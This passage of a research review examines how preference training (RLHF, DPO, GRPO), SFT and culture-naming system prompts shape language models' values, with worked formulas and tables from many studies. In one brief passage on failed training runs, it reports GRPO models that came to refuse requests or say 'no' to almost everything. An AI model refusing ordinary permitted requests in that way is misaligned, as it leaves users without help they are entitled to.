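Each answer keeps its probability from the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With only two replies and the reward gap from above, the odds are

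p(secular) / p(religious) = [ p_ref(secular) / p_ref(religious) ] × (0.66 / 0.34)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the last factor is about 1.94 to the tenth power, or 760. The trained model then gives the secular reply more than 99 per cent of the time and the religious one about once in 760 conversations, although 30 per cent of the raters nearly always wanted the religious one. With β at 0.5, the secular share would be 79 per cent. The model reproduces the 66 per cent in the data only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both replies equally often.

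DPO doesn't avoid this by skipping the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective, and it has the same optimum.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In their simplest example, 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, and a model that maximises reward with no KL penalty gives the first answer every time. The KL penalty reduces this effect but also carries over any bias in the reference model. Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing it with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimum matches the reward model's own distribution. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57, leaving most of it in place. Even a perfect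 match would reproduce only the pooled 66 per cent.

This exaggeration can be useful. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. If 66 per cent of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 99 per cent of the time is more accurate than its raters. But the formula makes minority answers rarer whether the minority is mistaken or has different values.

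Ordinary preference training also mostly ignores how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that fitting one reward to people with hidden differences works like a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns points for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 70 per cent of raters lean secular and choose the secular reply 80 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent care a great deal and choose the religious reply 99 per cent of the time. These rates imply a reward gap of about 1.4 for the first group and about 4.6 in the other direction for the second. If it makes sense to average strength of feeling across people, the religious reply is ahead by about 0.4. But training favours the secular reply, because it wins 56 per cent of the comparisons.

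*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every preference-training objective amounts to a rule for making collective decisions. It therefore matters whose preferences are collected. According to Zhang and colleagues, 28 people made most of the choices in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022.

Training would reach the 99 per cent figure if it ran all the way to the optimum, but developers often stop earlier. Rewards also depend on the message. If a user mentions a funeral mass, even secular raters may well choose the religious reply, so pooling their choices with everyone else's does no harm. Pooling suppresses the minority's answer mainly when the message doesn't indicate the user's values.

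### Candidates that barely differ

The example so far assumes that raters see both a secular and a religious reply, but a model usually writes the candidate responses, and often nobody checks that they differ in any way that matters. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from GPT-4o to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Someone who wanted to be told to get back to work could not express that preference by choosing among them.

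Preference optimisation trains a model only on the differences between candidate answers. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so whatever the two have in common largely cancels out. A devout rater who sees four secular condolence messages will pick the warmest, or perhaps the shortest, and the model will learn to write warmer or shorter messages.

Each reply that the models gave to the Meta survey's requests had only about a 4 per cent chance of being traditional, assuming the chance was the same for every reply. Collecting more choices from more people would not help much, because most of them would never see a traditional reply.

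Zhang and colleagues tested whether this stops a model from learning. They took their requests from PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. To create it, about 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to language models about subjects that mattered to them and chose between the replies. PRISM was the most diverse open dataset of its kind, although *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 40 per cent of the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

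The experiment used 5,463 of PRISM's opening messages for training and 608 for testing. It paired them with three different sets of candidates:

- four replies that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently
- the replies that PRISM's participants originally saw, which came from 21 older models
- four replies that Llama wrote together, after an instruction to represent "diverse values"

Zhang and colleagues call the last approach negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. On the everyday requests from their survey, it raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30 to 53 per cent. For the procrastination message, GPT-4o now suggested talking through the task in one reply, recommended starting with just five minutes of work in another, and defended slowing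 down in a third.

For each of the four ends of the Inglehart–Welzel axes, GPT-4o then compared the candidates in pairs and marked as chosen the one that best expressed that value. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B learned from these choices in four ways. The first method left the weights unchanged and put ten requests with their chosen replies into the system prompt. The others were SFT on the chosen replies, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a request, a judge scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

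Finally, GPT-4o compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means the training had no effect on the target value. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the six fine-tuned models for each target and set of candidates.

| Target value | Independent replies from Llama | PRISM's original replies | Replies written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
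| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Every fine-tuned model did better with candidates written to differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a jump from near chance to around 70 to 90 per cent. That is fair for three of the targets, but secular-rational values stayed between 55 and 70 per cent. Perhaps a reply that never mentions religion or authority has little room to become more secular, whereas a model can always add more praise for individuality and diversity. "Near chance" also slightly understates the results with PRISM's original replies, which got the models to 60 per cent or more on survival values.

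The fine-tuned models learned less from replies by 21 different models than from four deliberately different replies by one model, so using more models is a poor substitute for asking for replies that express different values.

The experiment isolates the effect of the candidates unusually well because a single AI judge supplied all the preferences for each target. Training on ordinary candidates mostly failed even without disagreement between raters. Using the same judge for labelling and scoring also makes sense, since the question was whether a model could learn that judge's preferences at all. The judge's scores are less certain evidence of whether people would recognise the values, because it agreed with human labels about 86 per cent of the time on the secular axis and 78 per cent on the self-expression axis.

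A model can have a high win rate without giving good answers. For example, one that mentioned God in every recipe would beat the original on traditional values. Some training runs also failed. One DPO model began counting upwards, which the researchers fixed by raising β, and GRPO models trained on ordinary candidates tended to refuse requests or say "no" to almost everything.

To prevent this, the researchers used a β of 0.4 in most of the GRPO runs with ordinary candidates, compared with 0.1 or 0.05 in most runs with varied ones. A higher β keeps a model closer to where it started, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it. For the smaller model and traditional values, β was 0.1 with both kinds of Llama replies, and the win rate still rose from 51 per cent with ordinary replies to 83 per cent with varied ones.

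With varied candidates, the ten-example prompts reached 77 and 86 per cent on self-expression but at most 59 per cent on traditional values. On survival values the smaller model scored 43 per cent, below both chance and its score with PRISM's original replies. Zhang and colleagues call this method "prompt steering", but the model had to infer the user's value from ten past choices because it wasn't stated in the prompt. They didn't test a far more direct instruction, such as "most of our users are religious".

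### What SFT has already settled

Raters influence a model late in its training, even when they have a good choice of candidate responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through SFT and preference optimisation to see when their stances changed. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used PRISM's messages to build 550 questions on 11 contested topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. A manual check of 100 answers agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time.

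SFT changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on one of two popular datasets, either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutrality of Llama-3-3B's answers by 38 percentage points, and neutrality had nearly peaked after 9 per cent of the training steps. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points.

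The datasets themselves have similar leanings. Of the examples relevant to the 11 topics, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, without noticing that they also teach it stances. A model trained on WildChat seems to pick up the caution about controversial subjects that OpenAI trained into GPT-3.5 for its own reasons.

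Preference optimisation then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers. They tried DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO, a similar method to DPO that needs no reference model. They describe the changes as minimal, and most of those they report are. The exception is climate change, where training on UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

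The likely reason is that the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, the same lack of contrast that Zhang and colleagues found. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to write two opposed answers to each of 9,453 requests. The supportive answer was always chosen in one version of the data and always rejected in the other.

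With this clear contrast, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were the chosen ones. When the opposing answers were chosen instead, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because it rarely gave opposing answers after SFT. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO barely moved the model in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and reducing the penalty's weight, β, did allow larger shifts. Contrast in the data therefore appears to be necessary for a large change but isn't always sufficient.

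The formula for the optimum shows how an earlier stage can outweigh the raters. Suppose that after SFT a model gives the religious reply to the grieving user only 4 per cent of the time, and that 66 per cent of the raters' choices now favour that reply. With β at 1, the optimum gives it in about 7 per cent of conversations, far below the raters' 66 per cent, because the model so rarely gave it after SFT. With β at 0.1, the figure is 97 per cent, and the secular reply almost disappears even though 34 per cent of the choices favoured it.

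These were small models, and the questions were more political than most that people ask a chatbot. But the result fits what Fernandez de Landa and colleagues saw in the Olmo models, where SFT accounted for most of the narrowing in the range of countries the models mentioned. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Josh Engels and colleagues, which reports that SFT drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini, so the pattern may extend to much larger systems.

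### What better comparisons can change

The experiments with varied candidates and opposed answers suggest that preference optimisation can teach a different set of values when given better data, and so does a larger study with newer models. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six existing preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for pairs in which one answer expressed a given value clearly more than the other. They collected 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values and used DPO to train a separate model for each value. This consistently moved the models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, towards the intended value.

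Ordinary datasets therefore contained the useful contrasts, scattered among pairs that differed in other ways. However, Liu and colleagues dropped 17 of their initial 66 values because public preference data contained too few examples. The values also came from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, so the study provides little evidence about values concerning religion or family in particular countries. Before DPO, the researchers ran SFT on data from which they had removed examples relevant to any of the values, which probably made the models easier to change.

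In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) found that human judgements can work too. Native speakers rated nine models' answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and the researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question for preference optimisation. Training on these pairs improved several models more than training on general-purpose preference datasets that were 3 to 17 times larger. Gemma2-9B's average score on Chinese questions rose from 6.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while the weaker Mistral-7B improved by less than 0.1.

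However, CARE largely tests whether answers about a culture are appropriate, and its raters agreed closely on that, so pooling their choices loses very little. The grieving user is a much harder case, because two people from the same town may want opposite replies.

The main large-scale attempt to make the candidate replies more varied is Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built after their experiments. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose between four replies, all written by Llama-3.3-70B, and then continued the conversation for one to three more turns. In the first turn, three replies came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated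 sampling.

Annotators were told to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. They also explained their choices in 44 per cent of the comparisons, which could help a developer distinguish preferences about values from preferences about length.

Community Alignment also had at least ten people answer each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a request splits people 70 to 30 or hardly divides them. Each PRISM conversation has only one participant, and *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, had to leave PRISM out because no two people rated the same item. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, so Community Alignment also gives a better picture of what each person wants.

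The annotators are not representative of their countries. All of them needed some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English, and only 7 to 17 per cent, depending on the country, had stopped at secondary school. In India, 69 per cent were men. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not match them on education.

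The variety of the replies is limited too, because what counted as "diverse values" depended on one American model. The researchers' prepared prompts also excluded politics, human rights and mental health, although annotators could raise political and religious subjects in their own messages.

An ordinary reward model trained on all this data would still merge the raters' preferences into one score. Varied candidate responses let the dataset include a minority's preference, but the Bradley–Terry formula and a small β can remove it during training. Training a separate model on each country's choices would help only if the main disagreements were between countries, and the Meta survey found them mostly within countries.

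Agarwal and colleagues' results fit this concern. They used the dataset to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B for India and Brazil with DPO, then compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with each country's profile in GLOBE, a survey of managers' cultural values in 62 societies. The Indian model came moderately closer to its country's profile, but the Brazilian one did not, despite having more training data. GLOBE is a hard test for these models because the annotators chose replies they liked and were not asked what was typical of their country. If Brazilians choose much the same chatbot replies as everyone else, training on their choices will teach a model little that is distinctively Brazilian.

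## How far does a system prompt that names a culture move a model?

A cultural prompt can be a single sentence. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) began with "You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan", or the same sentence with another country, and then asked a survey question. For comparison, they also asked each question without naming a country.

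To score the effect, Tao and colleagues used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists their subjects: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, post-materialism and personal autonomy. To place a model on the map, researchers subtract the average human answer from each of the model's answers and divide by the standard deviation, so that four-point and ten-point questions count equally. They then multiply the ten results by weights taken from the survey data and add them up, once for each axis. After a small rescaling, the score is the straight-line distance between the model and the country:

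d = √[(a_M − a_C)² + (b_M − b_C)²]

Here a and b are positions on the two axes, M is the model and C is the country's average respondent. For scale, GPT-4o with no country in its prompt was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

### The OpenAI models

The study began as a 2023 preprint, and the version published in 2024 covers five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. Naming the country reduced the average distance by 35 to 39 per cent for three models, from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, from 2.71 to 1.77 for GPT-4-turbo and from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4. The distance fell much less for the older models, from 2.39 to 2.11 for GPT-3 and from 3.35 to 2.83 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings of the prompt for every model except GPT-3, so a single wording can't explain the other models' gains. They didn't test changes of tone, which can also move a model on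 the map.

With the three GPT-4 models, the prompt brought answers closer to the survey for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. That share does not measure how much closer they came. GPT-3 also improved for 80 per cent of countries, but its average distance fell only 12 per cent. The remaining distance of 1.57 is still large. Tao and colleagues note that it is about the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

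For the other 19 to 29 per cent of countries, naming the country either didn't help or made things worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distances from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland each rose by about two units. Naming the country did help for Jordan, where the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

Much of this follows from where GPT-4o started. It was 0.20 from Finland by default, so nearly any movement would take it further away. If the prompt always put the model about 1.6 from the country it named, the match would improve only for countries that started further away than that. The share of countries that improve therefore depends partly on how many started far from the default. But starting distance can't be the whole explanation, because Finland ended up well beyond 1.6, and Taiwan, which had plenty of room to improve, went from 2.40 to 3.94.

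On this measure, a developer with Finnish users would have done better to leave Finland out of the prompt.

### Eight models and six countries

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, James Luther and Donald Brown tested newer models from more companies. They gave each model Hofstede's 24-question survey with a system prompt of the form "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question," naming China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Each model answered every question 50 times per country at the highest temperature setting, to imitate the variety of a human sample.

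The averaged answers give a score on each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Luther and Brown added up the absolute differences between these scores and the country's published ones, so a model that missed by 10 points on every dimension would be 60 points away. The table shows the sum of these distances across the six countries.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
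| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 699 | 962 | +37.6% |

Luther and Brown report larger percentage gains because they divide each change by the final distance. For DeepSeek-V3.1, they report the fall from 1,037 to 792 as 30.87 per cent, whereas this report gives it as 23.6 per cent.

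Seven of the eight models moved closer overall, though GPT-4.1 barely did. The eighth, Llama 3.1, moved away from the named country in five cases out of six. It had started with the smallest total distance because its default scores happened to be near those of Iran, India and France, so it had less room to improve. After prompting, its total was slightly below GPT-5's. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was closest to the published scores after prompting, and GPT-5 was second furthest.

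The results also varied by country. Averaged over the eight models, the distance fell from 159 to 124 for India, from 209 to 169 for Japan, from 210 to 173 for China and from 128 to 112 for the United States. It rose slightly for Iran, from 141 to 146, and more for France, from 164 to 186.

Oddly, every model given the French prompt landed nearer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. The models' total distance from the American scores was almost the same when the prompt named France (909 points) as when it named the United States (892). The French prompt did bring GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large somewhat closer to France than they were by default.

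When the prompt named China, no model came close to China's scores, including the two made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The nearest was Claude Opus 4, at 135 points away. GPT-4 was 121 points away with no country in the prompt and 175 when the prompt named China. GPT-5 was 181 points from China's scores when the prompt named China, but only 84 when it named Iran.

### Checking the distances

The distances in the table depend partly on constants that researchers choose for themselves. Hofstede's formula for each dimension includes one, and nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Luther and Brown chose theirs to put the middle of each scale at 50. Different constants would change every distance and could change which prompts seem to help.

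One way around this is to subtract one profile from another by the same model, which cancels the constant they share. The next table does this for GPT-5, using the scores that Luther and Brown report. The middle column is the difference between the published Chinese and American scores, and the last is the difference between GPT-5's scores with the Chinese and American prompts.

| Dimension | Published scores, China minus US | GPT-5, China prompt minus US prompt |
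|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +40 | +78 |
| Individualism | −71 | −89 |
| Masculinity | +4 | −11 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −16 | +48 |
| Long-term orientation | +61 | −4 |
| Indulgence | −44 | −103 |

GPT-5 gets the direction of the difference between the two countries right on power distance, individualism and indulgence, but exaggerates all three. It reverses the difference on uncertainty avoidance and almost entirely misses the large difference on long-term orientation. So the constants don't fully explain its errors on China.

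Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, turn this kind of comparison into two numbers. Let h be the list of six published differences between two countries, and d the list of differences in the model's scores. Then

share = (d · h) / ‖h‖² and discrepancy = ‖d − h‖ / ‖h‖

The share measures how far the model moves in the right direction. It is 100 per cent when the model moves by the full published amount. The discrepancy also counts movement in wrong directions. It is zero for a perfect match and 100 per cent for a model that gives identical answers for both countries.

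Asseri and Asseri applied this to JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV is related to the chatbots in the other studies, but it only assigns probabilities to answer options and never writes text. They described 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched on age and gender. In English, switching from American to Saudi respondents moved JEV's scores in the direction of the published difference by 87 per cent of its size. Yet the discrepancy was 62 per cent, mostly because JEV made Saudis much less long-term in outlook than Americans, while the published scores make them slightly more long-term.

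The same calculation for GPT-5's Chinese and American profiles gives a share of about 103 per cent and a discrepancy of about 105 per cent. GPT-5 moves about as far towards China as it should, but it also moves so far in other directions that its profiles capture the difference between the countries no more accurately than two identical profiles would. Reporting only the share would make this result look like a success.

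The published scores are an imperfect standard because they come from different samples and decades, and the survey's manual warns against comparing unmatched samples. Some of the apparent error may therefore be in the human scores.

### Naming a culture or writing in its language

A message in Hindi hints at where its writer lives, so developers might hope that the language alone could replace a cultural prompt. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the two. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the WVS. The questions were in 11 languages, and first-language speakers corrected the translations. Each language was paired with one country, except Arabic, which was paired with Egypt and other Arab countries.

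In one condition, the models answered in the local language from the perspective of "a human". In another, they answered in the local language and the prompt named the nationality. In a third, the prompt named the nationality but everything was in English. These instructions were in the user's message, not the system prompt.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté checked whether the models' answers varied between countries in the same way as people's. On Hofstede's dimensions, the average correlation was 0.10 when the prompt was in the local language, 0.28 when it also named the nationality, and 0.53 when it named the nationality in English. On the WVS questions, the figures were 0.23, 0.38 and 0.44. Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes caused by language only weakly matched how people in those countries differ.

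Adding the local language to a named nationality made this worse. Translation may be part of the reason, because the official versions of a question don't always match. For example, the WVS asks in English about "having casual sex", while the German version specifies frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Asseri and Asseri found a similar pattern with JEV. When they switched from English to Arabic, its Saudi–American difference shrank from 87 to 62 per cent of the published difference. Most of the reduction came with the language of the questions, and the language of the respondent's description mattered less.

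The advantage of English disappears on another measure. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared a country's whole pattern of answers across 23 WVS questions with the answers of a model prompted for that country. The average correlation was 0.57 when the prompt named the nationality in the local language, 0.55 when it named the nationality in English, and 0.47 when it used the local language without naming a nationality. A developer whose users write in Turkish therefore has no strong reason to switch them to English, but has a reason to name the country.

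The correlations behind these averages varied widely by country. With English prompts, the correlation was 0.92 for the Netherlands and 0.87 for the United States, but only 0.20 for India. Models with the Indian prompt matched American respondents (0.72) and German ones (0.67) far better than Indian ones. As with GPT-5 and China, the prompt changed the answers, but in this case models with the Arab prompt matched Indian respondents better (0.57) than models with the Indian prompt did.

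### Giving the model more than a country's name

If a country's name is too vague, a longer prompt might help. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed an early approach called "anthropological prompting". As Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe it, the study compared four models' answers with those of Egyptian and American respondents to the World Values Survey, and gave each simulated respondent a region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that the method improved the match for people from underrepresented backgrounds and made it more even across social classes and levels of education. All four models still matched Americans better than Egyptians.

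Other work on such descriptions is less encouraging. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite a study by Beck and colleagues of 17 models, in which adding demographic details changed up to 80 per cent of predictions but did not reliably make them more accurate. With JEV, changing the respondent's age shifted the answers about as much as changing their nationality. Each added detail can also lead a model to give a stereotyped answer.

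Real survey answers give the model firmer evidence of a culture's values. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, left out the country's name and began the prompt with five questions and the majority's answers. Without the examples, Llama 3 8B's answers in English differed from the American majority's at least some of the time on 117 of 237 questions. The examples brought its answers closer on 73 per cent of those 117, usually by removing most of the error.

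The method worked best when software picked examples worded like the question. A model that has just read that most Americans consider family important needs little knowledge of the culture to answer a question about friends. The 73 per cent also leaves out the 120 questions that Llama had already answered with the majority, so it doesn't count any of those answers that the examples moved away from the majority. Still, the method could help a developer who has survey data on a subject close to users' questions.

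Software can also write the prompt. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used DSPy, a framework that adjusts a prompt to improve a score. The study started from Tao and colleagues' map and a short handwritten prompt, "You are a citizen of X." DSPy then had a second model suggest other instructions, tried each one, and kept those that brought the answers closest to the survey positions of a set of training countries. The survey questions and the required answer format did not change.

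Eren and colleagues optimised the prompt on 80 per cent of the countries and measured distances on the other 20 per cent, then rotated the groups until every country had been in the test set, so a low distance can't come from memorising the answers for the test countries. The table shows results for MIPROv2, the more successful of the two DSPy optimisers they tried. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B generated the candidate instructions.

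| Model | No country named | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 (16×17B) | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten sentence alone cut the distance by 29 to 56 per cent, so Tao and colleagues' result also holds for open models. Optimisation reduced the remaining distance by 59 per cent for Llama 4 and by 19 to 25 per cent for Gemma and the two GPT-OSS models. It increased the distance by 39 per cent for Llama 3.3.

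The set-up mattered a lot. Eren and colleagues tested 20 combinations: the two optimisers, a large and a small model to suggest instructions, and five target models. Only eight combinations beat the handwritten prompt, one of them by less than 0.01. The handwritten prompt was very short, so part of the gain may come from simply writing a better one by hand and testing it. Developers who use an optimiser need to check the results for each country, because the software optimises an average and can leave some countries worse off.

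### Beyond questionnaires

A prompt optimised on ten survey questions has been shown to work only on those questions. Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues both warn that the gains may not carry over to longer writing or real conversations, and few studies have checked.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The study used no system prompt, but some of the messages included a sentence like "I am from India." Two other models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

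Naming a country made the advice more collectivist than it was in English with no country named. The shift was 0.5 standard deviations for Claude, 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and 1.2 for Gemini. These figures are rough because each model gave only ten replies with no country named. Once the message named a country, writing it in the local language made little further difference. Claude's advice became about 0.14 points more collectivist on the five-point scale, Gemini's became about 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no clear change. So the newer models also seem to respond more to a stated country than to a language, in advice as well as in questionnaires.

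It is much harder to tell whether the models moved far enough. Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the WVS would predict, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. Advice for Japan was less individualist than predicted. Each gap is the rating of a piece of advice minus the country's average survey answer on a topic such as divorce or obedience, rescaled to run from 1 to 5, and a 3 may not mean the same on both scales. The two rating models also agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and the overall average combines replies where the model was given a country with replies where it was not.

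Research on other kinds of writing offers some evidence that naming a culture moves a model. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that stating the cultural context in a prompt made models' answers significantly more local. This finding concerns whether an answer fits its setting, which is easier to achieve than getting the culture's values right.

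Survey scores can also miss problems that any reader would notice. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer as a Dutch person and describe its ideal job, it described running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. When answering as a Russian, Llama 3.1 sometimes began with "Comrade". Scoring uses only the number in such an answer, so a caricature can score as well as a sensible reply.

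The scores are also of little use for measuring disagreement within a country, because they compare averages. Luther and Brown collected 50 answers to each question to imitate a population, but most of Llama 3.1's dimension scores are exactly what the formulas give when all 50 answers to each question are the same. A model that always gives the same answer to a question could match a country's average perfectly and still represent nobody whose views differ from that average.

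Even a model that perfectly matched a country's position on the cultural map might not please users there. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries with different positions on that map and found that they wanted much the same chatbot replies.

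## Why do system prompts fall short as guardrails?

A system prompt can set a model's perspective, as in "answer as an average person from Brazil would". It can also serve as a guardrail, which forbids or corrects something the model would otherwise write, as in "do not assume that users are secular". Researchers mostly judge cultural prompts on averages, so a model whose answers are usually close to those of Brazilians counts as a success. But a guardrail has to work in every reply. If a model follows one in 98 per cent of its replies and its lapses are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 50 replies is 64 per cent.

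A prompt only changes how probable each answer is, so it can't guarantee anything. Some other guardrails offer firmer control. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) compares prompts with filters that screen finished answers and with rules that block certain tokens while the model writes. A blocking rule can guarantee, for instance, that the output fits a data format. But no blocking rule can enforce tact towards the bereaved, which is partly why developers use prompts.

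### One assumption for a whole country

A prompt that names a country covers millions of people who disagree with one another. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested how much of that disagreement a model recovers. Wang gave two small models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) descriptions of real respondents to the European Social Survey, 685 from each of 30 countries, and had the models answer 42 questions on each person's behalf.

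When the description gave only gender, age and birth year, the models' country averages were uncorrelated with the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Longer descriptions, with details such as education, income and political leaning, did not consistently improve the results. Within a country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the person described. The models seem to link each country's name to one set of answers, which they give whatever else the prompt contains.

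That expectation contains some truth, given the correlation of 0.52. But Wang points out that matching national averages can't show whether a model has learned people's attitudes or only the country's reputation. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries predicted a country's answers more accurately than either model did. The expectation can also be badly wrong, as it was for the models that were told to answer as French people but gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France.

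The problem is worse for a guardrail than for a survey simulation. Suppose a developer writes "our users are Brazilian, so respect Brazilian values", and the model takes "Brazilian values" to mean religious values. It will then misjudge secular Brazilians, even though its default replies may have suited them.

### Competing with training, style and other instructions

An instruction also has to overcome what the model learned in training. Suppose that telling a model to respect religious users multiplies the odds of a religious reply to the grieving user by ten. A model that gives that reply 40 per cent of the time by default would then give it 87 per cent of the time, but one that starts at 4 per cent would reach only 29 per cent. Real instructions may not multiply the odds by a fixed amount, but the example shows how the same instruction could be enough for one model and far too weak for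 another. It would also fall furthest short where the model's default leans most heavily against the desired reply, which is where a developer most wants a guardrail.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of competition in reward models. They built 18 value profiles from World Values Survey respondents, each with about 200 statements on subjects such as God, family and immigration. They then created 288 imaginary users by combining these with 16 style profiles, which recorded whether the user liked answers to be long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

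GPT-4o then wrote pairs of answers to 24 questions, such as "Do you consider family important?" The answers in a pair could differ in the values they expressed, their style, or both. Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two purpose-built reward models, read a user's profile and predicted which answer the user would prefer.

With no profile, the models leaned towards secular answers. With the full profile, the best model chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The benchmark's reference point is a model that sees only the statements relevant to the question, which scores over 99 per cent. That score is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the material on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly from the relevant statements alone. Still, the full profile contained those same statements, so the six models often failed to find them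 among the other 200 or to apply them.

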